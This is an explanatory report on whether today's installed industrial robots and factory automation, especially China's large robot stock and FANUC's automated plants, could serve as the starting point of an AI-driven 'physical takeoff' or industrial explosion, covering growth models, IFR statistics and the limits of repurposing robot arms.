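# Installed industrial robots and factory automation as the starting point of a physical takeoff

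## What is a physical takeoff, and what are its starting conditions?

A physical takeoff would be a period of very rapid growth in industrial output, beginning once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. Robots would do the work in the factories that make robots, and in the mines, foundries, power plants and building sites that those factories depend on. Much of their output would be reinvested in more such equipment, so the amount added would grow each year. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. It has never happened, and economists disagree about whether it will. If it did, it would break with the steady growth that industrial economies have had for about two centuries and shift military power, which rests on industrial capacity.

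Factories already hold about five million robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). In the standard statistics, an industrial robot is a programmable manipulator with several axes of movement, usually an arm fixed in a factory. Whether these machines and the countries that own them have a head start depends on how the loop would work and which parts of today's industry it would draw on.

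### Growth in proportion to itself

The installed base is the stock of industrial robots in use at a given date. Robot statistics also record installations, the flow of robots that factories newly put to work in a year. The doubling time is how long the stock, or the capacity to make robots, takes to double.

Suppose a group of automated factories starts with 1,000 robots. Over a year these robots build 400 more, while 100 wear out, so the stock ends the year at 1,300. If output keeps pace with the stock, the 1,300 robots build 520 in the second year and lose 130, which leaves 1,690. The stock grows by 30% a year, doubles about every 2.6 years and reaches nearly 13,800 after ten years. An ordinary factory with a fixed human workforce, by contrast, adds a net 300 robots every year however many are already in use. It too has 1,300 after one year, but only 4,000 after ten. The first year's figures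 are identical, so we can't distinguish the two cases by counting robots; we need to know who or what builds them.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, gives the general rule. A self-copying stock of machines K changes by sAK − dK each year, where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. In the example above, s is 1, A is 0.4 and d is 0.1.

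Any output that goes to other uses lowers s and lengthens the doubling time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider automated factories that can copy themselves in two years, with three-quarters of them being used to do so. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in roughly two and a half. For comparison, the world's actual stock of robots, which people build, last doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They tentatively estimate that a self-copying industry would at first double in around a year, though they call their work a rough research note.

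### Why it has not happened, and what AI would change

Machines have helped to make machines since the early days of industry, but no such explosion followed, because machines have always needed people. A crew with one driver gains nothing from a second excavator. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* recounts that land was the scarce input before industrialisation. Once factories could produce machines and more factories, labour became the bottleneck and wages rose. Economic output can buy more equipment but cannot quickly increase the population, so Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* attributes the limit on present growth to population growth.

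Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that "you cannot manufacture new workers". Without more workers, additional factories would stand empty. Binder observes that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

AGI, meaning AI able to do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, would remove the limit if it could also run machinery. Binder thinks it could, because robots have lacked control rather than physical ability. Industrial arms have surpassed human arms in force and precision for more than half a century, but they could not see or reason, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. The alternative was to have a human operate the machine from a distance, as people have done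 with radioactive material since the late 1940s. Machines can therefore already do skilled physical work under competent control. If AI supplied that control cheaply, a "worker" would consist of a robot and some computer chips, both of which are capital goods (goods used to produce other goods) that factories can make more of. Growth would then be limited by how fast factories, machines and infrastructure can reproduce themselves, which Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) sets out to calculate.

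MacAskill and Moorhouse are a little more cautious about robots. In 2025, they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they see both cost and control as barriers. They expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

A deeper objection is that machines would still do some tasks badly. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that these "weak links" limit the growth explosion, because the slowest step in making a product determines output, however fast the others become. Binder replies that if humans must still handle one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

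That answer assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task were the final fitting of precision gears, which few people knew how to do, the slack would be far smaller than twentyfold. But many of the jobs that seem hardest to automate are outside the loop. Trammell and Korinek show that capital can multiply rapidly even while human labour still limits the production of consumer goods, provided that machines can replace labour in making capital goods. For example, a shortage of childcare workers would not slow the output of machine tools. So the weak links that matter for a physical takeoff are those in mining, metalworking, electronics, construction and the other trades that produce machines.

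### The unit that copies itself is a network

The phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests one machine that assembles a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined something close to this in the 1940s and 1950s. His "kinematic" machine floats in a sea of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, checks each against a list of instructions and joins the right ones together. It then copies the instructions into the new machine. Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out the weakness that somebody else has to supply the parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. By that standard, even a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy would count as reproducing itself.

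That volume, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, took up the harder problem of a factory on the Moon that would start from local rock. The study team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" of equipment that would mine, refine, make parts, assemble them and eventually build a second factory. The team called the central difficulty closure, meaning the share of its own parts and processes that a production system can provide for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper on lunar manufacturing, explains that full closure requires the factory to make every component of itself and all the tools needed to make those components.

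No single factory on Earth comes near this. A robot arm contains motors, bearings, gearboxes, castings, cables, sensors and chips. Each comes from a plant full of other machines, which were made in other plants. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will replicate themselves. They expect that only a whole set of factories will do so, with machines producing parts for machines that produce parts for further machines. The set that has to double includes many machines that look nothing like a robot, such as presses, furnaces, cranes, excavators and chip-making equipment. A count of robot arms therefore measures only one part of the system, and doubling the arms without the rest would not double its capacity.

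### Three stages

Industry would move from today's factories to a closed loop in stages. Davidson and Hadshar describe three, with gradual transitions between them.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system can follow what they do and advise them as they work, while other systems reorganise whole plants and coordinate large projects. This requires AI to improve only at cognitive work, so it could happen before good robots exist. The paper's guess is that physical output would grow about tenfold before human limits stopped further growth.

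The second stage is the autonomous robot factory. As robots improve, people do a shrinking share of the physical work, until machines directed by AI can do every step, including making more machines. Production capacity then begins to grow in proportion to its size. Humanoid robots might be common early on, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but factories built for machines would have less use for them.

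The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machinery that could build a wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. This stage is the most speculative of the three, and today's factories matter least to it. An existing industrial base would matter most in the first stage and in the transition to the second, when people and conventional equipment would have to build the first generation of autonomous plants.

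### What the loop would start from

Five features of today's industry are plausible starting conditions for a physical takeoff: installed robots, automated production lines, the capacity to make capital goods, parts suppliers, and skilled manufacturing workers.

Installed robots are the easiest type of automation to count, but most do fixed jobs, and Binder describes today's economy as having few autonomous robots at all. Automated lines also include conveyors, presses, computer-controlled machine tools and inspection equipment, which robot statistics leave out. A plant can run with very few people and few robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect owners to begin by using existing equipment of this sort to make robots, so the first factories would not all have to be built from scratch.

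A country can own many industrial robots and still have little capacity to make capital goods, since a car plant with a thousand robots produces cars. The loop first needs the industry that produces robots, machine tools, generators and factory buildings, which in rich countries is small next to the production of consumer goods and services. In the sector-by-sector model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), the small size of the American capital-goods sectors is the main constraint in the early years.

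Parts suppliers matter because a robot maker can't ship robots if it is missing even one component. Supply is also unevenly spread across countries. For humanoid robot parts, McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of precision bearings at 40%, Japan's at 25% and Germany's at 20%. It puts China's share of the permanent magnets used in motors at 90%.

Skilled workers are one of the starting conditions because they would build, install and debug the first autonomous factories, and would do the physical work during the AI-directed stage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI systems instruct German workers in German factories on how to build new kinds of robots. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, its author expects most manufacturing after AGI to take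 place elsewhere, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

### Whether, when and who

People who say that the industrial base "matters" for a physical takeoff may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that the base decides whether the loop can start. That depends on closure, so the range of things an industry can make matters much more than the quantity. The Moon factory's seed was to weigh only 100 tons, but it had to be able to develop every function that replication required. World industry as a whole already makes all its own equipment with human help, so it lacks only a substitute for the humans. A single country is in a weaker position. As Forethought notes, no country could produce advanced semiconductors alone without a heavy short-term loss of output, and a large stock of robots does not change that.

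A second meaning is that the size of the base determines when the takeoff comes, or at least when it becomes large enough to notice. Under steady proportional growth, an industry that starts with twice the capacity reaches any given size one doubling time sooner. How long that is depends on the speed of the loop, and the larger start affects only the timing. In a simple model in Binder's second part, investing more of the economy's output in the first autonomous factories brings the takeoff forward without changing the growth rate it settles into.

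The remaining claim is that the installed base decides which country leads. Liza Tobin made a version of this claim to a US congressional commission on China, calling manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and saying that it gives the country significant leverage as AI transforms physical industry (Tobin 2025). Because this claim is about relative size, it can fail even if the other two hold. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger country pulls further ahead unless the smaller one can catch up through trade or copying. If the rates differ, the starting ratio matters less each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output or disregard environmental rules, neither of which depends on how many robots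 they own today. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, but a country could gain those two years through better AI or looser regulation as well as through its factories.

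## How many industrial robots are there, and what share does China have?

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Factories installed 603,000 robots during the year, up 11% (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026). Most published robot counts come from IFR, a non-profit that represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers. IFR compiles figures from suppliers and national robotics associations into a yearbook, *World Robotics*, whose latest edition came out in September 2026.

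China installed 354,000 of those robots, or 59%. The United States was second with almost 38,500, and Japan was third with 36,219. South Korea installed 30,000, Germany fewer than 25,000 and India almost 10,500. China also accounted for nearly all the growth. Its installations rose by about 59,000 between 2024 and 2025, while the world's rose by about 61,000. Installations outside China grew by only about 1%, because falls in Japan and Europe's largest markets cancelled out most of the gains in the United States, India, Brazil and elsewhere.

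### China's share of installations and of the stock

The 59% is China's share of one year's purchases. Its share of the installed base is smaller because its factories began buying robots in large numbers later than those in Japan, Germany or the United States. At the end of 2024, China had 2,027,190 of the world's 4,663,698 robots, or 43%, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). That was about one and a half times the stock of Europe and the Americas combined. China accounted for 54% of installations that year.

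News reports sometimes confuse China's share of the world's robot stock with its share of annual installations. Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) described the stock of 2,027,000 robots as "accounting for more than half of global demand". The press release behind that story, IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), applies the 54% figure only to installations. The difference matters for a physical takeoff because a country could use its whole stock at the start, not just one year's purchases.

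| | Robots in use, end of 2024 | Share of world stock | Installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,027,000 | 43% | 354,000 | 166 |
| Japan | 450,500 | 10% | 36,200 | 446 |
| United States | 393,700 | 8% | 38,500 | 307 |
| South Korea | about 392,000 | 8% | 30,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | about 280,000 | 6% | under 25,000 | 449 |
| World | 4,664,000 | 100% | 603,000 | 132 |

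IFR's September 2026 announcement gives the 2025 robot stock only for the world, but its method allows a close estimate for single countries. IFR calculates a country's stock by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, except in Japan, where the national robot association reports the stock directly. A country's stock at the end of 2025 is therefore its 2024 stock, plus its 2025 installations, minus its 2013 installations.

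That last item is about 185,000 robots worldwide. If as many as a third of them were in China, the Chinese stock was 2.32 million at the end of 2025, and it can't have been above 2.38 million. It was probably about 2.35 million, or 46% of the world total. Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) gives 393,700 robots for the United States at the end of 2024. American factories were installing between 21,000 and 26,000 a year around 2013, which puts their 2025 stock at roughly 410,000, or 8% of the world total. China's stock therefore went from about five times the American stock to nearly six times in one year.

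### How good the stock estimate is

IFR estimates the number of robots in use by assuming that each one works for 12 years and then leaves service at once, rather than by counting robots in factories. Müller, who directs IFR's statistics, acknowledges that this is rough. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the average was nearer 15 years. Tax authorities in Germany and the United States let companies write robots off over five or six years, which probably understates their working life, since owners can refurbish them. Müller expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years, though.

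The estimates depend heavily on how long robots are assumed to last. A five-year life would give a world stock of about 2.8 million instead of 5 million, while a 15-year life would add roughly half a million. A shorter life would also raise China's share, because its robots are newer on average. China installed about 55% of the world's new robots from 2023 to 2025, so if robots everywhere lasted five years, more than half of those still working would be in China. But if cheap, short-lived models are found mainly in China, the official figure overstates China's share.

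The service life also determines the wear-out rate, the d in the growth formula sA − d. In 2025 factories added new robots equal to 13% of the existing stock, and IFR removed about 4% as too old, which leaves the reported growth of 9%. Removals are small because most of the world's robots are recent. Removals will grow as the big purchases of the late 2010s reach the age of 12, and factories will then need more new robots each year to keep the stock constant.

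The installation figures are more reliable than the stock figures, but they have problems too. When a supplier can't say when a robot went into service, IFR accepts shipment data instead, so the total includes some robots that are in transit, in a warehouse or with the engineering firm that will set them up. If a reseller exports a robot without telling the manufacturer, the robot is counted under the wrong country. By law, China's robot association can report only its members' sales. IFR also collects data directly from companies, but some small Chinese makers could be missing.

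China's robots may also be overcounted. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and start-ups to inflate their sales. The size of either error is unclear. Neither is likely to erase China's ninefold lead over the United States in annual installations, but small year-to-year changes in the Chinese figures are less reliable.

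### Robots per worker, and why China's figure fell

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, from April 2026, puts South Korea first with 1,220, followed by Singapore with 818, Germany with 449 and Japan with 446. The United States ranks eighth with 307, and China ranks 22nd with 166.

Only months earlier, IFR had ranked China third. In the *Foreword* to the 2025 yearbook, Scheuter (2025) put China at 567 robots per 10,000 workers, ahead of Germany and Japan. The number of robots did not change between the two publications. IFR attributes the new figure of 166 to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Two million robots at a density of 567 imply about 36 million manufacturing workers, whereas a density of 166 implies about 122 million. The older worker count probably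 covered only certain types of employer.

The same correction explains the fall in the world average from 177 to 132. Those two densities imply that the count of manufacturing workers worldwide rose by about 90 million, and China's revision accounts for about 86 million of that. The figure of 567 is still in circulation and makes China look more automated than Germany, so it matters which version a comparison across time uses.

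On the revised figures, China has by far the most robots but still relies heavily on people. Its robot density is half that of the United States and little more than a third of Germany's. But it rose by 17% in 2024, compared with 4% in North America. If both rates continued and the United States kept pace with its region, China would overtake the United States in a little over five years. Jeff Burnstein, who heads the North American automation trade association A3, told the trade news site The Robot Report that China is likely to advance quickly at its present pace of adoption.

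The size of a country's head start depends more on how many robots it has, what they can do and which industries own them than on its robot density. Density shows how far robots have spread through a country's existing factories. Singapore has the second-highest density in the world because it has few manufacturing workers, but its robots could not do much to start an industrial explosion.

### Which Chinese industries buy the robots

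Three industry groups accounted for 72% of the robots China installed in 2025. Electrical and electronics makers were the largest buyers with 96,400 robots, or 27% of the total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The car industry followed with a record 78,900, up 38%, and the metal and machinery industry with 78,700, up 44%.

IFR's metal and machinery category is the closest to the loop in which machines build machines. It includes steel and aluminium works, metal parts, machine tools, industrial equipment and construction machinery, most of which a physical takeoff would need early. It also includes metal furniture, doors and hand tools, so not all of those 78,700 robots help to make capital goods. The electronics category likewise covers motors, sensors and chips, which go into robots, but also televisions and game consoles. Robots in car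 plants would need new programs and tools before they could make anything else.

Adoption in other Chinese industries has been erratic. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) reports that food and beverage companies installed 37% fewer robots in 2025, after an 86% jump the year before, while paper makers installed 15% more. Textile firms cut their installations by 92%. Swings this large suggest that a few large orders, or changes in what companies report, dominate the figures for the smaller categories.

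### Who makes China's robots

Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. They first outsold foreign suppliers there in 2024, with a 57% share. A decade ago, China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues.

Chinese suppliers' sales rose by 15% in 2025, but their share slipped because foreign suppliers' sales rose by 27%. Part of the reason is probably that car makers, which buy mostly foreign robots, bought far more that year, while food and textile firms, which buy mostly Chinese ones, bought fewer. In 2024 Chinese companies supplied only 31% of the robots that China's car industry bought, against 59% in electronics, 80% in food and beverages and reportedly all of those in textiles. The customers with the longest experience of automation still often prefer Japanese and European machines, which suggests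 that Chinese suppliers have not caught up everywhere.

The 55% classifies robots by the supplier's nationality, not by where they were built. Foreign robot companies also manufacture in China, so Chinese factories may build a larger share of the robots installed there than this figure suggests. A country can also have many robots but make few. The United States has the third-largest installed base but few domestic suppliers, and it imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025). Its 410,000 robots would be of some use at the start of a physical takeoff, but having them is not evidence that American factories could build another 410,000.

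### China's robotics strategy

IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's growth to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. In 2014, Xi Jinping had already called for robotics to be a priority, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 listed it among ten strategic technologies. The government followed with a five-year plan for the robot industry in 2021 and a 2023 action plan for using robots more widely. Grant-Chapman and colleagues find that the industry met or exceeded most of the government's targets for 2025.

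Public money has gone to both robot makers and buyers. The same study cites a Reuters report of more than $20 billion in government support for robotics in the months around the start of 2025, including grants, loans, tax breaks and investment from state funds. A national fund announced in March 2025 is meant to direct $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years. Cities also have their own schemes. In 2014, Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of robots bought from local manufacturers.

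It is hard to tell how much of the growth these policies caused. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think commercial reasons were arguably more important, above all the size of China's manufacturing sector, which gives robot makers nearby parts suppliers and customers. An ageing population and rising wages would also have pushed factories to automate even without subsidies.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, focuses more directly on AI. It aims to turn Chinese AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to IFR's *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*. IFR notes that the plan places commercial humanoid robots only towards the end of the period, and it expects wide adoption of AI in conventional industrial robots to take five to ten years. If that estimate is right, many of the arms that China is installing now will still be in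 service when AI control becomes common. The robot counts don't show whether owners could upgrade those arms or would have to replace them.

### What IFR expects by 2029

IFR forecasts that the world will install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year over that period, which would bring China's installations to between 430,000 and 520,000 in 2029. It bases its forecasts on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. Last year it forecast 575,000 installations for 2025, which was about 5% too low, although a body that represents the industry might be expected to err on the high side.

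Under the 12-year rule, these forecasts imply a world stock of about 6.8 million robots at the end of 2029, with China's share probably just over half. The stock would grow by a little under 8% a year and double in about nine years at that rate. That is slower than the last doubling, and far slower than the one year that Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate for a self-copying industry. Growth has slowed in China too, where the stock doubled in the three years to 2024 but would take nearly five years to double again at the 2025 growth rate.

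The industry's forecast shows no sign of a takeoff, but this is only weak evidence against one. The forecasters are extrapolating demand from factories that people run, and they are not trying to predict a new kind of robot that could build other robots.

### What the count leaves out

IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that has at least three axes of movement and can be adapted to different uses. Each machine counts as one unit, so a small arm that places components on a tray adds as much to the total as a large one that lifts car bodies. A robot with modern cameras and force sensors also counts the same as a ten-year-old machine that repeats one motion. The total includes a few machines outside ordinary industry, such as robot bartenders and other industrial-type arms in service jobs, which have had their own class since 2024.

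IFR's industrial robot counts leave out much factory automation. They exclude presses, conveyors and machine tools, as well as equipment that only loads and unloads a particular machine tool, dedicated machines for assembling circuit boards, chip handlers that run under another machine's control, and automated warehouse storage. IFR classes the wheeled vehicles that carry materials around a plant as service robots, and if such a vehicle has an arm on top, only the arm counts as an industrial robot. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a car factory in Chongqing that completes a car every 60 seconds with more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles. The industrial robot counts would include only some of those machines and none of the fixed equipment around them.

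IFR's count leaves out manipulators that a person operates remotely, because they are not automatically controlled. This exclusion is a particular problem for forecasts of a physical takeoff, since Binder's argument that control is the main thing robots have lacked relies on these machines. If AI could take over from the human operator, some of the most useful hardware at the start of a takeoff would be missing from today's count.

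The stock figure also doesn't measure how much robots are used. IFR counts a robot as operational for 12 years, whether the buyer uses it to weld around the clock or bought it for the subsidy and rarely switches it on. For 14% of the robots installed in 2024, IFR doesn't even know the buyer's industry.

Finally, the count includes only the robot arms, not the grippers or welding torches attached to them, or the fixtures, safety fences and software needed to make a working station. Specialist firms called system integrators usually supply these, and Müller describes the availability of such firms as "quite often the bottleneck" in adopting robots. A country that wanted to switch 100,000 arms from making car bodies to making gearboxes would first need the integrators' engineers, or AI systems able to do their work.

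## How much of robot-making can today's robots do?

Industrial robots mainly do four kinds of work. Handling robots move things, such as by loading a machine tool or stacking boxes. Welding robots guide a torch along a seam, assembly robots fit parts together, and painting robots spray paint. The same basic arm can do most of these jobs, within the limits of its reach and strength, but it usually does only one once a factory has set it up.

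### What ties an arm to one job

An arm's program, tool and fixtures are all specific to its job. The program is a list of positions and speeds, which a conventional arm runs through whether or not a part is in front of it. The tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, suits parts of a certain shape and size. The fixtures are frames that clamp every part in the same place, so that the program's positions are correct. If a part is a centimetre out of place, a welding arm will miss the joint. To move an arm from car doors to gearbox housings, a factory would have to change all three and check again that the arm can't hurt anyone.

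Even small changes to a robotic production line are expensive. In a research brief for MIT's Work of the Future task force, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) found that manufacturers often need an outside integrator to make minor updates. Robot makers use different programming interfaces and communication protocols, so an engineer who knows one system can't simply take over another. As a result, industrial robots often pay for themselves only in high-volume production at large firms.

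Cobots, which are arms designed to work safely beside people, have not made integrators unnecessary as some had hoped, according to Stieler (2026) in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, because even supposedly simple robots need extra equipment, a risk assessment and someone who knows the process. Stieler is a consultant who studies the integrator market and may be inclined to stress its importance, but the MIT brief suggests the same.

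The arm is also a minor part of the cost. The Robot Report estimated that the industrial robot market would be three times as large if it included software, peripheral equipment and engineering. A guide on a company blog, *Industrial Robot Integration*, lists costs totaling about $110,000 to $280,000 for a typical robot cell, meaning an arm with everything it needs to do one job. The arm and its controller account for 30% to 40% of that total.

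Controls, integration and programming make up 25% to 35% of the cost of a cell, and commissioning and training another 5% to 8%. If AI did all of this for free, a new cell would still cost more than half as much as before. But a factory that already had the arm and its safety fencing would need only a new gripper and new fixtures, so it could start an old arm on a new job for roughly 20% to 35% of today's price for a new cell. That would be a real advantage for a country with over two million arms, though someone would still have to make the grippers and fixtures.

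### Could AI put existing arms to new work?

If Binder is right that robots have lacked control rather than hardware, much of the installed base could do far more than it does now. Binder sees progress in both high-level control and fine movement. Large language models can increasingly supply high-level control, and people already use them to run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. For fine movement, developers record humans operating machines remotely and train AI systems on the recordings. These systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

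Simple grippers may also be enough for much harder work. Binder points to the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Amputees have used it to farm and weld, although they often have a second hand to help. Many jobs need fingers only because people do them. A robot can have a screwdriver mounted on its arm instead of picking one up.

This evidence is good on what machines can do but much weaker on how fast and reliably they do it. Binder notes that remote manipulators were worth using only where a person could not be present. One reason is that they still needed an operator, a need that AI would remove. But if they were also slow, AI control might not help as much. Binder also gives no success rates, speeds or running times for the newer AI-controlled robots, all of which a factory manager would want.

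Existing factory automation sets a demanding standard for reliability. FANUC, a Japanese company that has produced more industrial robots than any other manufacturer, put into practical use in 2002 robot cells that could run for 720 hours without staff, according to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). At one operation a minute, that is 43,200 operations. An AI controller that succeeded at 99% of operations would fail about 14 times a day at that pace. To have an even chance of completing the 720 hours without a failure, it could fail only about once in 62,000 operations.

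However, some failures don't have to stop the line. FANUC's cells repeat a step when a camera fails to find a part, and an AI controller might be much better than a fixed program at noticing a mistake and trying something else. So the figure to look for in trials is how often a robot needs human help. A robot that drops one part in a hundred could still be useful if it picks the part up again, but it could not run unattended overnight if it needed help every hour.

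Training robots still takes a lot of human work. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready* (Rui, 2026) describes visits to Chinese robotics companies in April 2026 with about 30 investors, founders and operators. At a training centre in the city of Liuzhou, each task required 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, or five to eight working weeks for one person. Many of the recorded movements were unusable. Visitors who tried the work found it much harder than it looked.

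Those hours matter less if many robots can share the result. Each arm needs its own gripper, but software is almost free to copy, so 300 hours of demonstration would come to about 11 seconds per arm across 100,000 identical arms. But the installed base contains many makes and models. When Rui asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, the attitude was that this could be solved later. If it can't, only the most common models will be worth retraining, and a country's total number of arms will overstate how many it can put to new work.

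Rui also found that robotic hands were the main topic among Chinese manufacturers this year, and that most of these hands go onto ordinary factory arms rather than humanoids. One contract manufacturer described large industrial robots as impressive but inflexible, and better hands are meant to fix the inflexibility. One hand Rui saw has 38 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and sells for $85,000, about as much as an expensive arm. The demand for hands suggests that Binder is right about the arms but perhaps too quick to dismiss the hardware at the end of them, and that owners will often be able to upgrade their old arms instead of scrapping them.

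None of this refutes Binder, whose argument is about AI that can do whatever a human worker can. Such an AI would presumably learn a new task from a few examples, as people do. Today's training methods show only that robots can't do this yet.

### How FANUC makes a robot

An industrial arm consists of metal links joined by motors and reducers, plus a cabinet of control electronics. FANUC is a good test of how much of this equipment machines can make, because it builds many of the parts itself and has been trying to automate its own plants for more than 40 years. IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* put its output at around 8,000 robots a month, with capacity for 11,000. The descriptions of its factories come from the company, which sells automation and has an incentive to show its plants at their best, so its accounts of the work people still do are more informative than its claims about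 what is automated.

Making a robot begins with castings. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots cast metal parts for the company's motors, take them out of the machine, bend them and remove the rough edges. For the larger parts of the arm, the company's description starts only when raw workpieces arrive at a machining plant.

The largest of these plants, near Mount Tsukuba, opened in 2018 and covers about 40,000 square metres. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a robot that picks workpieces out of a jumbled pile with an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, and driverless vehicles that carry them between stages. The plant has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. The robots use cameras to locate the workpieces, adjust their grip to the size of each one and load it into a machine tool for cutting. A large robot then holds the part while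 a small one smooths its edges, so no person has to clamp it into a fixture.

The plant shows that cameras and adjustable grippers can make an arm less specific to one task without general-purpose AI. FANUC describes everything there as automated "from input to output", but in the same account it says that visual inspection and screw inspection are still difficult to automate. It also mentions climate monitoring that helps prevent heatstroke, which implies that people work there.

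FANUC's list of factories includes none for reducers, chips, bearings, magnets or steel, so how automated its suppliers' plants are matters as much as how automated its own are. The supply of reducers could limit how fast anyone builds robots.

Motors are among the robot parts made with the most automation. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant that combined two older ones in June 2024. It makes shafts, flanges and other components, and machines handle every step from supplying material to cleaning, inspection and shipping. They also do some set-up work that machinists would normally do, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe. In another factory, robots fetch the finished components, then assemble, test and pack the motors, though FANUC claims only "a high level of automation" for this stage.

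Robots also assemble the amplifiers that power the motors. They fit the circuit boards, cooling fins and fans, and FANUC says that every step up to testing is automatic. But this assembly starts with finished boards, and the chips on them come from an industry that uses very different machines.

The controller's metal cabinet illustrates how long full automation can take. A cabinet is a simple product compared with a reducer or a motor, and according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company has cut, bent, welded and painted cabinets automatically since 2000. The first building had problems with small stoppages and inefficient handling of parts. For a second building, in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added storage between the stages and gave the robots cameras. A third followed in 2016 with more checks on bends and welds. In 2022 FANUC renewed the first building, giving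 it 40% more capacity than the third and automating the cleaning of dies. After more than two decades, FANUC, one of the world's leading automation companies, still aims to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

AI engineers might have reached the same design in far less time, since much of the delay was presumably in noticing problems and working out how to solve them. But each improvement also required new equipment and time to see how it performed.

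People seem to matter most in final assembly. FANUC says that finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping, but it doesn't claim that robots do all the assembly beforehand. It is more explicit about how it builds other machines. Robots assemble the tool changers for its small machining centres on their own, but many cobots work alongside people to make the spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutting tools. Workers and cobots also work together to assemble the heavy parts of its injection-moulding machines and wire-cutting machines. These machines are capital goods, and FANUC uses some of them to make robot parts, so a physical takeoff would also have to automate the work people do to assemble them.

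Some testing also depends on the customer. Stephen LaMarca, a technology analyst who visited FANUC, describes customised robots that had to perform the buyer's exact task before the company packed them. In a physical takeoff, most buyers would be other automated factories, which might order long runs of identical machines and need less of this testing.

### The 30-day claim and "dark factories"

FANUC's European website attributes the company's long unmanned runs to machining. Loading and cutting metal is only one stage of making a robot. The popular story that FANUC's robots build other robots for 30 days at a time with nobody present probably comes from the 720-hour (30-day) figure from 2002, which describes robot cells.

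Such stories go back to the plant's beginnings, when FANUC announced a factory where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention" (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). It was to produce robots and other equipment worth $70 million in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million after five years with 200. An ordinary machinery factory with that output would have needed more than ten times as many people. According to FANUC's own history, however, the new factory's achievement in 1980 was unmanned machining at night.

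Removing nine-tenths of the workers would not create a self-copying industry, though it would be a large gain for an ordinary business. If each new factory needs 200 people instead of 2,000, the same workforce can run ten times as many factories, a little over three doublings, before growth stops for lack of staff. To keep growing, the industry would have to keep reducing the number of people per factory as fast as it added factories.

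The same caution applies to "dark factories", plants that supposedly need so few people that the owner could turn off the lights. China has some heavily automated plants, such as the Chongqing car factory that Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe. But the speed of the line and the number of robots don't show how many people repair the equipment, inspect the cars or prepare the line for a new model. A plant can also employ many workers in other halls even if one hall runs in the dark.

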